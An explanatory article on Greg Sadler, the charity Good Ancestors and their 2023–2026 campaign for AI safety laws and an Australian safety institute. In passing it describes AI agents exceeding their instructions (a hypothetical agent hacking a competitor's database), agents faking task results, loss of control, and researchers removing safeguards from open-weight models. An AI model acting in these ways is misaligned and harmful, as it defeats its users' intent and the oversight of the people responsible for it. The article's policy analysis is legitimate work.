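# Greg Sadler and Good Ancestors: the campaign for AI safety regulation in Australia

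## Greg Sadler, Good Ancestors and their first submissions in 2023

Greg Sadler is an Australian policy advocate and former public servant. He is chief executive of Good Ancestors (earlier called Good Ancestors Policy), a charity that presses Australian governments to prepare for catastrophes. He is also the spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety, a coalition that has published joint letters to ministers and parliament since 2023. Both groups want the government to do more about the dangers of advanced AI, and the charity has argued for binding rules and a public body to test the most capable systems. The dispute has always been about whether Australia needs such rules or can rely on existing laws. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had proposed AI safety mandates by 10 November 2026 (The AIMN, *Monash experts*, 2026).

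### The charity and its money

Sadler worked in government before moving into advocacy. Good Ancestors' appeal on Manifund, a website where donors pick projects to support, describes a 15-year public service career that included work on the COVID-19 response, cyber security and counter-terrorism, and a period as a senior political adviser. The notes to Sadler's 2023 conference talk, *Good Ancestors*, list him as secretary of Effective Altruism Australia. Effective altruists use evidence to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many prioritise preventing human extinction. Good Ancestors shares that concern. Its job advertisement *Policy Officer* gives its purpose as improving humanity's long-term future through "evidence-based policy advocacy". According to the Manifund appeal, about 80% of the charity's effort goes into AI safety.

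Good Ancestors was very small when it wrote its first AI submissions. CivicGraph's *Good Ancestors Policy Ltd* (2026), which reproduces data from the charity register, lists one full-time-equivalent employee, six volunteers and spending of $146,000 for 2023. The charity has since hired Luke Freeman, who used to run the donation-pledge organisation Giving What We Can, and Emily Grundy, who researched AI governance at MIT before joining.

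According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the American blog Astral Codex Ten gave one of its commenters, Nathan Ashby, a grant in 2021 to begin policy work in Australia, and that work eventually became Good Ancestors. Ashby recommended Sadler to continue it. Sadler received $65,000 from the blog's grant programme in 2024, as a listing on Manifund shows, and another $65,000 in 2025.

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work, gave much more than those sums. Its *Good Ancestors Policy* records two grants totalling $582,000 over two years. The charity says that it does not want more than half its income to come from one donor. To stay within that limit, it would have to match Open Philanthropy's roughly $291,000 a year with money from elsewhere, which is more than four times one blog grant. The appeal presents this as a reason to give, since each small gift "unlocks"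 more money from a large funder. Small gifts are harder to find because, as Good Ancestors' *Donation FAQs* explains, Australian tax law does not let donors claim a deduction for gifts to charities that work on existential risk.

One donor who gave Good Ancestors $5,000 through Manifund thought the charity was reasonably likely to close despite the funding, and shared some of another donor's worry that Australian policy matters little to catastrophic risk. The counterargument was that other countries copy Australia. Australia was the first country to require plain tobacco packaging, and more than 20 others followed.

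### What a submission can do

In an Australian consultation, a government department publishes a paper with questions and accepts written answers from anyone until a closing date. In a parliamentary inquiry, a committee of politicians collects submissions, usually publishes them, calls some of the people who wrote them to a public hearing, and then reports with recommendations. The government can ignore the results of either, so a submission has no formal weight. It does put an argument on the record, where an official or a committee may take it up, and it may lead to an invitation to a hearing. Witnesses may be challenged there. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) describes a senator demanding to know why Walsh, an AI professor, had not given the committee the tough questions for American AI executives that he later criticised it for not asking.

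Good Ancestors supplements its documents with what its appeal on Manifund calls an "inside game" of meetings with ministers and advisers and an "outside game" through the media, churches, unions and community groups. The charity reports that officials sometimes say they have heard similar ideas from other sources. This is some evidence that the method reaches officials, but poor evidence of independent support, since the charity helps prompt those other sources.

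### The federal consultation and the letter to Husic

The first large test came on 1 June 2023, when the Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened a consultation on a discussion paper called "Safe and responsible AI in Australia". As Floreani (2023), in *Submission*, noted for the group Digital Rights Watch, the department wanted views on how to reduce the risks of AI, by anything from regulation to voluntary principles. Good Ancestors feared that the government was passing over the largest risks in pursuit of economic benefit. Good Ancestors' *Safe and Responsible AI* lists the five things it asked for:

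1. The government should acknowledge that AI could cause catastrophic or existential harm.
2. Its risk management should cover present harms such as algorithmic bias, worse versions of them such as personalised scams, and new dangers such as "rogue AIs".
3. It should lead and join international agreements on the full range of risks.
4. It should build expertise at home, with money for safety research and an Australian AI laboratory.
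5. The legal system should hold people accountable for harm that AI causes.

The charity also ran workshops around the country and online to help the public write their own submissions. Yanni Kyriacos, who had worked with Good Ancestors on a submission, later wrote to politicians asking for meetings and described the submission's first demand in almost the same words the charity had used.

On 21 July, while the consultation was still open, Australians for AI Safety published its letter to the industry minister, Ed Husic. The signatories asked him to consider longer-term risks in global agreements and to support more safety research in universities. Sadler used sharper language in the group's media release, *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, accusing Husic of ignoring possible catastrophes and dismissing them as "darkly negative". Richard Dazeley, a professor of AI at Deakin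 University who signed the letter, went further than its text, saying it was neither safe nor ethical to release ever more advanced systems before people had the tools to analyse and monitor them.

Outside the campaign, Gradient Institute's *Submission response to AI regulation discussion paper* (2023) supported the complaint about the discussion paper, also finding that the government had not addressed the new public safety risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. But Information Age's *Does AI pose the same threat as nuclear war* reported that digital ethicists considered warnings of extinction to be hype that drew attention away from the technology's real dangers. Sadler replied in the media release that the signatories wanted AI safety to be "part of the mix".

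### Four kinds of dangerous AI

Good Ancestors set out its thinking in a 24-page submission to the New South Wales parliament's own inquiry into AI. *Submission No 18, Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023) reached the committee on 18 October. It sorts the dangers by the kind of system that creates them.

A **dual-use capability** is an ability that has useful purposes but could also cause serious harm. The charity worried most about elections and biological weapons. It cited an exercise by Soice and colleagues in which students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and obtained a list of four potential pandemic pathogens, an explanation of how to make them from synthetic DNA, and the names of suppliers unlikely to check orders. This information is far from enough to make a working pathogen. The charity also quoted Dario Amodei, head of the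 AI company Anthropic, who had told the US Senate that July that AI might fill in the missing steps within two to three years. That period has now passed, and developers take the possibility seriously enough to build safeguards against it. In May 2025, Anthropic released a model under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make such weapons.

Good Ancestors wanted the government to talk to developers first. If developers failed to regulate themselves, the charity said, the government should consider making it a crime to create or use an AI system with dangerous dual-use capabilities and "insufficient safeguards". It did not say how a court would decide whether safeguards were sufficient, which a criminal offence would need to make clear. It also proposed compulsory watermarks on synthetic pictures and video, and a requirement for DNA suppliers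 to screen orders, which it raised again in later years.

**Toxic AI** was the charity's name for products with no legitimate use. Its example was the "undress" app, which turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. People in Spain had already used such tools on pictures of dozens of girls. The charity asked the government to keep a list of toxic products and ban them outside settings such as research and law enforcement.

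**Unpredictable AI** has a valid use but can behave in harmful ways that nobody intended. A business that buys a chatbot cannot inspect or repair it, yet the developer may use licence terms to pass the risk on to that business. Good Ancestors' main remedy was for the law to keep the developer liable, and it also wanted regulators to push back on such licences. This is among its better arguments, because the developer is best able to reduce the danger.

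**Autonomous AI** carries out complex tasks without human intervention, and a **rogue AI** is an autonomous system that pursues dangerous goals. There was little evidence of rogue AI in 2023. An anonymous user had set up a program called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, but it only did some research on nuclear weapons and posted hateful messages on Twitter. Because its user meant it to be destructive, it is a better example of misuse than of loss of control, in which a system acts against the intentions of its developers or users and people cannot reliably stop it. The charity attributed the program's failure to weak capabilities and correctly warned that this protection would not last. By 2026, companies were selling agents that work through long computing tasks with little supervision. The charity's proposals were modest compared with the danger it described. It recommended that New South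 Wales work with other governments on rules for developers, fund safety research in universities and use the nearer problems as practice.

### The second axis

Good Ancestors' central criticism was that New South Wales officials judged the risk of an AI system by what they used it for. The charity wanted a "second axis" for the risk of the system itself.

Its example was a state agency that puts a chatbot on its website to help customers. An assessor who looks only at the use sees a customer service tool. But the developer may have trained the underlying model on text about suicide and persuasion techniques, and may have no reliable way to stop the model from combining them. If the chatbot persuades a resident to end their life, the assessment has missed the risk, and the agency has also failed the state's own ethical principles. It cannot be transparent, because nobody can explain why the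 chatbot answered as it did, and nobody is accountable in the ordinary sense, because no official decided that it should answer that way.

The charity based this on the real death of a man in Belgium after he had conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. Its source was a newspaper report that gave his widow's view of the cause, and its account of how the training data led to the death was openly a presumption. The argument does not depend on that case, though. A scripted menu and a large language model could serve the same use at a help desk, but the range of things that could go wrong would differ. A good review of the use would cover those risks only if the assessor knew what the model could do, which requires testing it.

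The charity therefore also asked for a national laboratory. It pointed to bodies that Singapore, the European Union and the United Kingdom had set up. It wanted New South Wales to help create an Australian one and use it to check the systems the state bought. From 2024 it developed this into a proposal for a safety institute.

### The chess argument

New South Wales relied on a human to take responsibility for decisions that AI supported. Good Ancestors called this sensible for the present but unlikely to last, and used chess to explain why. When a weak chess program suggests a move, a skilled player can accept or reject it and explain why. As the program improves, the player adds less, until tests show that overruling the program usually makes the result worse. By then the player cannot explain the program's choice, and so cannot explain why they agree with it. If the program then plays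 thousands of games at once, against the clock, the human is still formally in charge but in practice approves whatever it suggests.

The argument works best for fast, repeated decisions with a clear measure of success, such as winning in chess. Decisions about a child's care or a person's housing often have no such measure, so it is harder to show that human involvement made them worse, and the person affected may be owed reasons however accurate the decision is. People can also oversee a system without reviewing every decision, by limiting what it may do, auditing samples and hearing appeals. The charity's solution was to make AI systems transparent, which led to the most demanding proposal in the submission.

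### Could a developer pass the interpretability test?

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Good Ancestors proposed that New South Wales not allow a new frontier model until its developer had done enough interpretability research to satisfy the government that unpredictable behaviour was "highly unlikely".

No developer could have met that condition in 2023. Good Ancestors acknowledged this in the same document, citing significant gaps in the research and calling better interpretability the "longer-term solution". Developers still cannot meet it as of December 2026. Researchers can now trace parts of the computation behind some answers, but companies still judge a new model largely by how it behaves in tests, which cover only the situations that somebody thought to try. Widespread use makes the standard even harder to meet. If a chatbot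 behaves dangerously in one conversation in 100,000, most people would call that highly unlikely, but a million conversations would still produce about ten such failures.

Read literally, the proposal was an indefinite ban on new frontier models in one Australian state. It would have left older models in place, including any that were less safe than their successors, and the state had no obvious way to stop residents from using foreign models over the internet. A narrower version in the same submission is easier to defend. As a customer, the government would write interpretability requirements and shared liability into its contracts and refuse to deal with developers that would not accept the liability. It would still have had to accept partial evidence of interpretability or buy nothing.

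### The kitchen knife and the Mars colony

According to Good Ancestors, federal officials saw the matter differently. At a public meeting on the national consultation, a senior public servant said AI was like a kitchen knife, dangerous in narrow circumstances but useful every day, and probably did not need its own regulation. A government adviser at the same event said that worrying about the largest risks was like the Wright brothers thinking about how to regulate a colony on Mars. The charity named neither speaker, and its summary is hostile because it opposed their views.

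It answered the knife comparison by arguing that undress apps have no productive use, that knives are not about to become suddenly more capable, and that nobody is running experiments that could lead to autonomous knives. The undress app refutes the idea that no AI product needs its own law, but it does little to settle the harder case of a general-purpose model, which, like a knife, has many harmless uses. For such models, the argument depends mainly on the point about capability, because a rule that suits this year's model may not suit the next one.

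Good Ancestors replied that the Mars comparison put advanced AI about 150 years away, contrary to most expert opinion. It cited a 2022 survey in which 48% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but that figure measures how worried the researchers were, not when they expected advanced AI. The charity made a stronger point by citing Australia's Chief Scientist, who had set such risks aside because they were two to five years or more away and "difficult to forecast". A government takes about two to five years to write and pass a complicated law. The adviser could still have argued that nobody can draft good rules for a machine whose design is unknown, and the charity did not address that objection.

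It did suggest that the federal government might change course at the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom was to open on 1 November 2023 with sessions on misuse and loss of control. Australia attended, and Husic announced in *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit* that it had joined the European Union and 27 countries in a statement that AI should be safe and human-centric. The declaration did not bind its signatories to pass domestic laws. Ministers said in the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* that they were considering mandatory guardrails for developing and using AI, and would meanwhile work with industry on a voluntary standard.

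## The case for a safety institute and binding rules, 2024 to mid-2025

On 26 March 2024 the Australian Senate set up a committee to examine the country's adoption of AI, including the risks. Good Ancestors used the inquiry to develop its 2023 request for a national laboratory into a proposal for an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI and studies its dangers. Australians for AI Safety also asked for an institute, in a joint submission from more than 40 experts. They argued that people often learn safety lessons only after something goes wrong, and that this would be too late for systems near or above human ability.

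Sadler gave evidence on 16 August, as did Soroush Pour, whose start-up Harmony Intelligence tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. According to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, Pour argued that an institute would help create a new export industry. His own company could expect to benefit from that industry. Lee Hickin of Microsoft also supported Australia joining the other countries that had institutes. The idea had some support outside the campaign, although an institute without legal powers would impose little on a company like Microsoft.

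### What the institute would do

In *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, Good Ancestors said the institute would evaluate advanced AI systems, drive research into the safety of frontier models, and work with similar bodies abroad.

To evaluate a model, testers check whether it can do dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, and record how far it gets. The results would supply the measurements that the charity's "second axis" depended on. Research would improve the tests, and working with foreign partners would save a small institute from repeating work done elsewhere. But the institute would need a developer's permission to examine a model before release, because none of its three tasks gave it the power to require access.

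The Australian government had already founded a National AI Centre in 2021. Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* records that the centre helps small businesses adopt AI, supports the local industry and promotes responsible practice, and that it was writing a voluntary safety standard at the time. Sadler praised the centre but told the senators that its work on adoption was a "competing requirement with safety". He wanted a British-style body that would focus on the next generation of frontier models.

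The worry is reasonable even if everyone at the centre acts in good faith. Officials who succeed when more businesses use AI have a reason to give less weight to bad news about it. The two jobs also need different staff, because someone who can advise a shop on buying a chatbot may not know how to test whether a model could help a terrorist make a virus.

### What Australia agreed to in Seoul

The campaigners also argued that Australia had already promised an institute. Australia had joined an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and they said the participants committed to "create or expand AI safety institutes".

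Those words are in the declaration, but the full sentence is weaker. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand safety institutes, "research programmes and/or other relevant institutions", so a government could satisfy it with a research programme. After the summit, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) announced a modest plan for Australia to join an international network of safety institutes and for the department itself to coordinate the work at home.

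Over the next year, the campaign made stronger claims about what Australia had committed to. In Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025), Sadler called Australia the only signatory yet to meet its "obligations". Two months later the group wrote that Husic had promised in Seoul to create an institute. Its media releases named institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but none in France, Germany or Italy, whose leaders had signed the same declaration. The campaigners could fairly say that Australia had joined a network of institutes without having one, but not that this breached the declaration's text.

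### The ten guardrails

On 5 September 2024 Husic and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten binding duties, called mandatory guardrails, for high-risk and general-purpose AI. The department's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) described the existing regulatory system as "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI.

They proposed to define high risk partly by use. A company would consider how an intended or foreseeable use might harm people's rights, health, safety or legal position, or harm groups and society at large, and how severe and widespread the harm could be. Low-risk uses, such as planning parcel deliveries, would stay outside the rules. The rules would cover general-purpose models separately, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with them. This was close to the second axis that Good Ancestors had wanted New South Wales to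 adopt.

Developers of the systems covered, and the organisations that deploy them, would have to:

1. set up and publish a process for accountability;
2. identify and reduce risks;
3. secure their systems and manage the quality and origin of their data;
4. test models and monitor them in use;
5. enable people to oversee the system and step in;
6. tell users when they are dealing with AI or its output;
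7. give affected people a way to challenge what it does;
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. undergo an assessment to show that they comply.

The department offered three ways to make these duties law. Parliament could add them to existing laws sector by sector, pass a framework law that other laws would refer to, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy.

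Good Ancestors welcomed the proposal in *Mandatory Guardrails*. It considered the paper much more mature than the 2023 paper because the department now acknowledged catastrophic harm and loss of control. The charity supported meaningful duties on frontier developers and thought a duty to find and manage foreseeable risks could make a real difference at the leading AI companies. Its main criticism was that a single set of duties for all systems, developers and deployers would probably regulate some too heavily or others too lightly, or both.

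It is difficult to write one testing duty that suits both a hospital buying a tool for reading X-rays and a company training a frontier model. The hospital can keep records and let a doctor overrule the tool, but it cannot inspect the model's inner workings. A duty that the hospital can meet will require very little of the frontier company, which may need to spend months testing for dangerous abilities. If officials write the duty for the frontier company instead, the hospital may give up on the tool. The department had anticipated part of this problem by asking how each duty should apply to different parts of the supply chain. The charity wanted more of the burden to fall on the frontier developers.

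Opponents of the guardrails made a related complaint. In its *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, the Center for Data Innovation, part of an American think tank called the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, objected that a general duty to test does not specify what the test is for. A court may need to know whether a system is biased, while a power company may need to know whether it is reliable. The centre wanted the government to set goals for each sector before imposing any duties. That would suit courts and power companies but not frontier models, which do not belong to any one sector.

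### Could Australian rules change behaviour abroad?

Good Ancestors also urged Australia to be "courageous" and make sure its domestic rules shaped global behaviour. This could work for duties that a developer performs once for the whole world, such as testing before release whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. People in every other country would benefit if Australia required that test, while a requirement to notify Australian users would have no effect elsewhere.

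However, the company might leave Australia rather than comply, since the country has only about 27 million people. The Center for Data Innovation reported that major technology companies had already delayed or withheld the release of models in the much larger European market because of the European Union's AI Act. The Kingston AI Group, made up of Australian AI professors, told the Senate committee that Australia should hold companies to their claims about their products rather than try to regulate an industry that operates largely overseas.

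Australia is more likely to have influence if other governments copy its rules, as they did with plain tobacco packaging. A government seeking this influence would have good reason to write rules compatible with its partners' rules, which the department already intended to do.

### The senators disagree

The committee reported in November 2024. The majority recommended an AI Act for the whole economy and wanted its list of high-risk uses to name general-purpose models. The senators cited Good Ancestors' submission and noted Sadler's call for an institute, but did not include one in their 13 recommendations.

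Independent senator David Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, quoted Sadler on the National AI Centre's competing role and recommended that the next federal budget fund a national AI safety centre. At the hearing, after witnesses described what Canada and the United Kingdom spent on their institutes, Pocock had said it seemed "very doable". He also wanted the government to introduce the guardrails in parliament's next sitting period.

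The conservative opposition, an alliance of the Liberal and National parties known as the Coalition, was more cautious. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds said parliament should pass an AI Act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that changes to existing laws could not. They feared that an Act would hold back businesses while productivity was hardly growing. They supported extending workplace safety law to genuine risks from AI, and they called the government's "complete inaction" on AI policy a disgrace.

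### Does distrust of AI cost money?

In January 2025 Good Ancestors asked the Treasury for $8 million to $50 million a year to run the institute. The lower figure was about the annual cost of the government's whole 2024–25 package for AI policy and adoption. In its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26*, the charity argued that the institute would more than pay for itself. It said Australians were slow to use AI because they distrusted it. If they could see a public body making AI safer, they would trust it more and use it sooner, and the economy would grow faster.

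In a 2024 poll by the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, 52% of Australians said AI's potential risks to society outweighed its potential benefits, while 45% said the reverse (*Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) reported in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* that four in five Australians thought preventing catastrophic AI risks should be as high a priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Their team at the University of Queensland surveyed 1,141 adults online between 18 January and 5 February 2024 and adjusted the results to match the census.

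*Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports that respondents to the Queensland survey chose their top three priorities for the government, and that they picked preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes most often. Australians for AI Safety reported this as the answer of "most respondents", but the most popular option may not have had a majority. An effective altruist fund paid for the survey. The question about a global priority also suggested the comparison with nuclear war to respondents, so it is poor evidence of how much they worry about AI unprompted.

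There is less evidence that worry keeps people from using AI. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, described a follow-up survey of 933 Australians. Asked what stopped people using AI, 57% named privacy and 32% said they did not trust the companies making it. Nine in ten said that safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would raise their trust, but people often say such things in surveys without later changing what they do. Someone who does not want a chatbot to see their medical records would also gain little from an institute that checks whether models can help build weapons, and more from stronger privacy law.

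The charity valued AI adoption at between $45 billion and $600 billion a year by 2030. The lower figure comes from a 2023 report by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry group. The report estimated that generative AI could add $45 billion to $115 billion a year, depending on how quickly people adopted it. The higher figure appears to come from an older McKinsey estimate of $170 billion to $600 billion for AI and automation. If so, the charity combined the low end of a forecast for generative AI with the high end of a forecast for a much broader group of technologies.

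Good Ancestors also stretched the Tech Council's estimate, which ranged from $45 billion with slow adoption to $115 billion, about 2.6 times as much, with fast adoption. The charity's pre-budget submission described this difference correctly, but a few months later its *Australian AI Policy White Paper* called it a "2.6x opportunity from higher trust". People also adopt a technology because it is cheap and useful, so trust cannot account for the whole difference.

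The charity also cited a forecast that the world will spend US$276 billion by 2030 on AI assurance, the business of checking that AI is safe. The forecast appears to come from a 2024 market report by Juniper Ventures, a firm that invests in AI safety start-ups. Because the figure is global and comes from an investor in the field, it gives little idea of what Australia could earn.

Good Ancestors pointed out that its proposed institute would cost at most about 0.1% of the yearly benefits of AI adoption. The cost should be compared with only the benefits that the institute itself would cause, but this comparison also supports the charity's case if the institute has any real effect. At $50 million a year, the institute would pay for itself by closing less than a thousandth of the $70 billion gap between slow and fast adoption. The same arithmetic would justify almost any cheap programme, though,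 so the charity still needed evidence that an institute would raise trust at all.

The Center for Data Innovation argued that once a country has a basic level of regulation, further rules do not necessarily increase trust, which tends to grow as people become familiar with a technology. It expected the fear of generative AI to fade as earlier panics had. It cited Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that automatically matched income data and sent 470,000 wrong debt notices to welfare recipients. It blamed poor administration and missing legal checks, which AI rules might not have fixed. Good Ancestors drew a different lesson from the scandal, citing a royal commission's recommendation on oversight of automated decisions as a reason for the government to employ people who understand such systems.

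Later polling counts against the idea that familiarity reassures people. When the Lowy Institute repeated its question in 2026, after AI had become much more common, 64% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. In *Artificial intelligence majority say risks outweigh benefits*, Lyons-Jones found the same trend across age, education and income groups. But the result is also awkward for Good Ancestors, because AI use spread while worry grew. People may happily use a chatbot at work and still fear what AI will do to society. It would help to compare the growth in adoption in countries that created institutes with that in similar countries that did not, but neither side did so.

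Jisoo Kim, founder of the company Clear AI, made a better commercial argument in Australians for AI Safety's *The $600 Billion Question* (2025). Kim compared AI to cars, whose buyers do not have to crash-test them and are not liable if the brakes fail. A business that is keen on AI may still hesitate if it could be held responsible for a model's faults. Clear duties on developers would ease that concern whatever the public thinks, but an institute alone would not settle who is liable.

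### The 2025 election and the white paper

Australians for AI Safety campaigned for both proposals before the federal election of May 2025. It published an open letter on 24 March asking the next government to create a safety institute and pass an AI Act. It also launched a scorecard that showed voters where parties and candidates stood. More than 200 experts, public figures and members of the public had signed the letter by 7 April.

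The group reported the results in *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party and the right-wing Trumpet of Patriots fully supported both policies, as did Pocock and some other independents. The Libertarian Party generally opposed them as "government schemes". Neither Labor nor the Coalition, the two sides that could realistically form a government, took a clear position. The Coalition accused Labor of failing to act but did not say whether it would create an institute or pass an Act itself.

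Sadler made a different case to readers interested in defence in *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025), an article for the security website The Strategist. He argued that the United States was deregulating its technology companies and racing China, so American developers were less likely to deal at the source with dangers such as cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control. He also argued that Australia needed its own expertise because an ally could use Australian dependence as a bargaining chip. The United Kingdom had recently renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and Sadler thought "security" might suit the Australian one too.

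Sadler also admitted that an AI Act might have a "rocky political path". An association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta had complained to the US government about Australia's plans for high-risk models, and an Act could become part of a trade dispute. Sadler thought an institute would avoid this risk. It would, partly because it could not compel those companies to do anything. The security argument for an institute is also hard to reconcile with the economic one. The economic argument depends on the public seeing the institute at work, but security bodies usually keep much of their work secret.

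Labor won the election, and Tim Ayres replaced Husic as industry minister. *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) records that Australians for AI Safety sent Ayres the open letter on 14 May, his first day in the job. The group also drew attention to Good Ancestors' white paper for 2025 to 2028. Good Ancestors asked the government to start the institute, make the voluntary safety standard more specific about advanced AI, and bid to host a future AI summit.

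The charity's proposed AI Act would focus on transparency and accountability and use flexible regulations to define which systems were high-risk. This partly answered the 2023 objection that nobody can write good rules for machines that do not yet exist, because a government can usually change regulations faster than parliament can amend an Act. That flexibility would also make it harder for companies to predict their legal obligations a few years ahead, although the charity said the Act would provide regulatory clarity. For the longer term, the charity suggested a global treaty that could cap the capability of AI systems, which would go much further than anything in the guardrails.

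## Existing laws and a new institute, mid-2025 to 2026

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, argued that rules written specifically for AI should be a last resort. It estimated that AI could add about $116 billion to the economy over ten years and feared that badly designed regulation would reduce that gain. It said regulators should first look for gaps in existing laws. If they found one, parliament should amend the law, preferably in a way that applied to any technology, and consider AI-specific rules only if that failed. The commission wanted the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until regulators had finished looking for gaps.

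There are good reasons to rely on existing laws. A bank that refuses loans to women breaks discrimination law whether a manager or a model made the decision, and a second law on the same subject would mostly create more legal disputes. The approach works less well for dangers outside every regulator's job, because nobody is then responsible for finding the gap.

The governing Labor Party was divided. Ayres, the new industry minister, favoured a "lighter touch", while Husic still wanted a framework for the whole economy. Good Ancestors responded with its own gap analysis.

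### The stress test

The charity published its *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test* on 19 August, with Sadler as lead author. The charity borrowed its method from the United Kingdom's National Risk Assessment, which ranks dangers by likelihood and severity. It surveyed 64 people who worked on AI, public policy, cyber security, national security or law. For each of five threats, they judged whether the government's current measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how bad the harm would be.

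Moderate harm meant at least 9 deaths or $20 million in costs, and "significant" harm meant at least 41 deaths or $200 million. "Likely" meant a chance of 55% or more. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on the national cyber security strategy, gives these results:

| Threat | Current measures inadequate | Moderate or worse harm likely | Significant or worse harm if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
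| Unreliable agents, which bungle a task or fake the results | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions, which go beyond what the user wanted | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

The threshold for moderate harm is only $20 million, about 75 cents per Australian, and one bad software failure at a large company could cost that much. It is therefore easy to believe that unreliable agents will cause moderate harm, and the finding is not very alarming. By contrast, few of the experts thought loss of control was likely to do even moderate harm within five years, but 54% thought it would be catastrophic if it happened, with more than 1,000 deaths or $20 billion in costs.

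*AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) compared the stress test's results with the British government's assessment of other dangers, and concluded that losing control of an AI system was about as likely, and about as harmful, as a pandemic. This comparison is shaky because pandemic risk can be estimated from past pandemics, while there is no record of past losses of control on that scale.

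The choice of experts also matters, because people who study AI risk for a living know more about it than most but are also more likely to have chosen the subject because they think the risk is large. Alexander Saeri and Jamie Freestone, who contributed to the stress test, later signed one of the coalition's open letters. A rating of "inadequate" also does not distinguish between a missing law and an understaffed regulator, which more money could fix without a new law.

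Sadler's best argument, which did not rely on the percentages, was that no regulator was responsible for general-purpose AI models themselves. In Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), he agreed that the medicines regulator should handle AI in medical devices and that the aviation regulator should handle AI in aircraft. The charity concluded that both sides of the Labor Party were partly right. Existing regulators could deal with many of the risks if they had the resources, but an AI Act should require developers to assess their models and add safeguards before release.

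### An agent breaks into a database

One of the charity's examples shows a gap in existing law. A company asks an AI agent to do market research. Without being told to, the agent breaks into a confidential database, perhaps a competitor's, to get the information.

Breaking into a computer is a crime under the federal Criminal Code. For the basic offence, a prosecutor must prove that a person intended to cause the access and knew that it was unauthorised. Nobody at the company intended it or knew about it. The agent broke in, but a court cannot convict software, and the developer did not have this database in mind when it built the agent. Good Ancestors warned in its cyber submission that existing offences might be hard to apply when the criminal act and the criminal intent are separated in this way.

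The competitor would do somewhat better in a civil court. Once the company learned where its research came from, a judge could stop it from using the confidential information. Getting compensation from the developer would be harder. Consumer law's guarantees to customers would not help, because the competitor had bought nothing from the developer. It would probably have to sue for negligence and show that the developer had not taken reasonable care. Australian courts have hardly begun to decide what reasonable care means for an AI developer. *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, by researchers at ADM+S, a university centre that studies automated decision-making, noted that there were almost no test cases on AI in negligence, consumer law or discrimination law.

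A supporter of the Productivity Commission could answer that parliament should amend the Criminal Code instead, perhaps by making it an offence to run an agent recklessly, which would be quicker than writing an AI Act. But a prosecution comes after the break-in, and the defendant would be the company using the agent, which had little chance of discovering beforehand that it might behave this way. An Act that set testing standards for developers could prevent some break-ins, and it would also give judges a standard for deciding whether a developer had taken enough care.

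### Consumer law and cyber security

The government reviewed one area of law at a time. In October 2025 the Treasury published its review of AI and consumer law. The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* summarises the outcome as finding that Australians had the same strong protections for AI products as for traditional ones, with only "minor opportunities" to clarify the rules. Good Ancestors complained to a ministerial adviser that the Treasury's worked example of AI risk was a robot vacuum cleaner bumping into furniture.

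The example suits consumer law because it involves a manufacturer, a faulty product and a customer who wants compensation for the damage. Even if the Treasury was right about all such cases, its conclusion would not cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer. The conclusion is good evidence that consumer law works for consumers, but the government could not treat it as evidence that existing law as a whole was enough.

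Good Ancestors had been making a similar case about cyber security since October 2024, when a parliamentary committee examined a package of cyber bills. Good Ancestors' *Cyber Security Legislative Package* argued that laws meant to prepare the country for unexpected disasters had to cover AI. On 29 August 2025, when the Department of Home Affairs was planning the next stage of the national cyber strategy, the charity complained that the department had mentioned AI only generically in a plan that ran to 2028.

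The submission was strongest on open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the numerical settings that make them work, so users can retrain them. The charity cited an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from such models, raising their compliance with dangerous requests from less than about 5% to about 95%. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the charity wanted open-weight models to meet a higher standard before release. An Australian law would have no effect on copies already circulating and would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with no business in the country.

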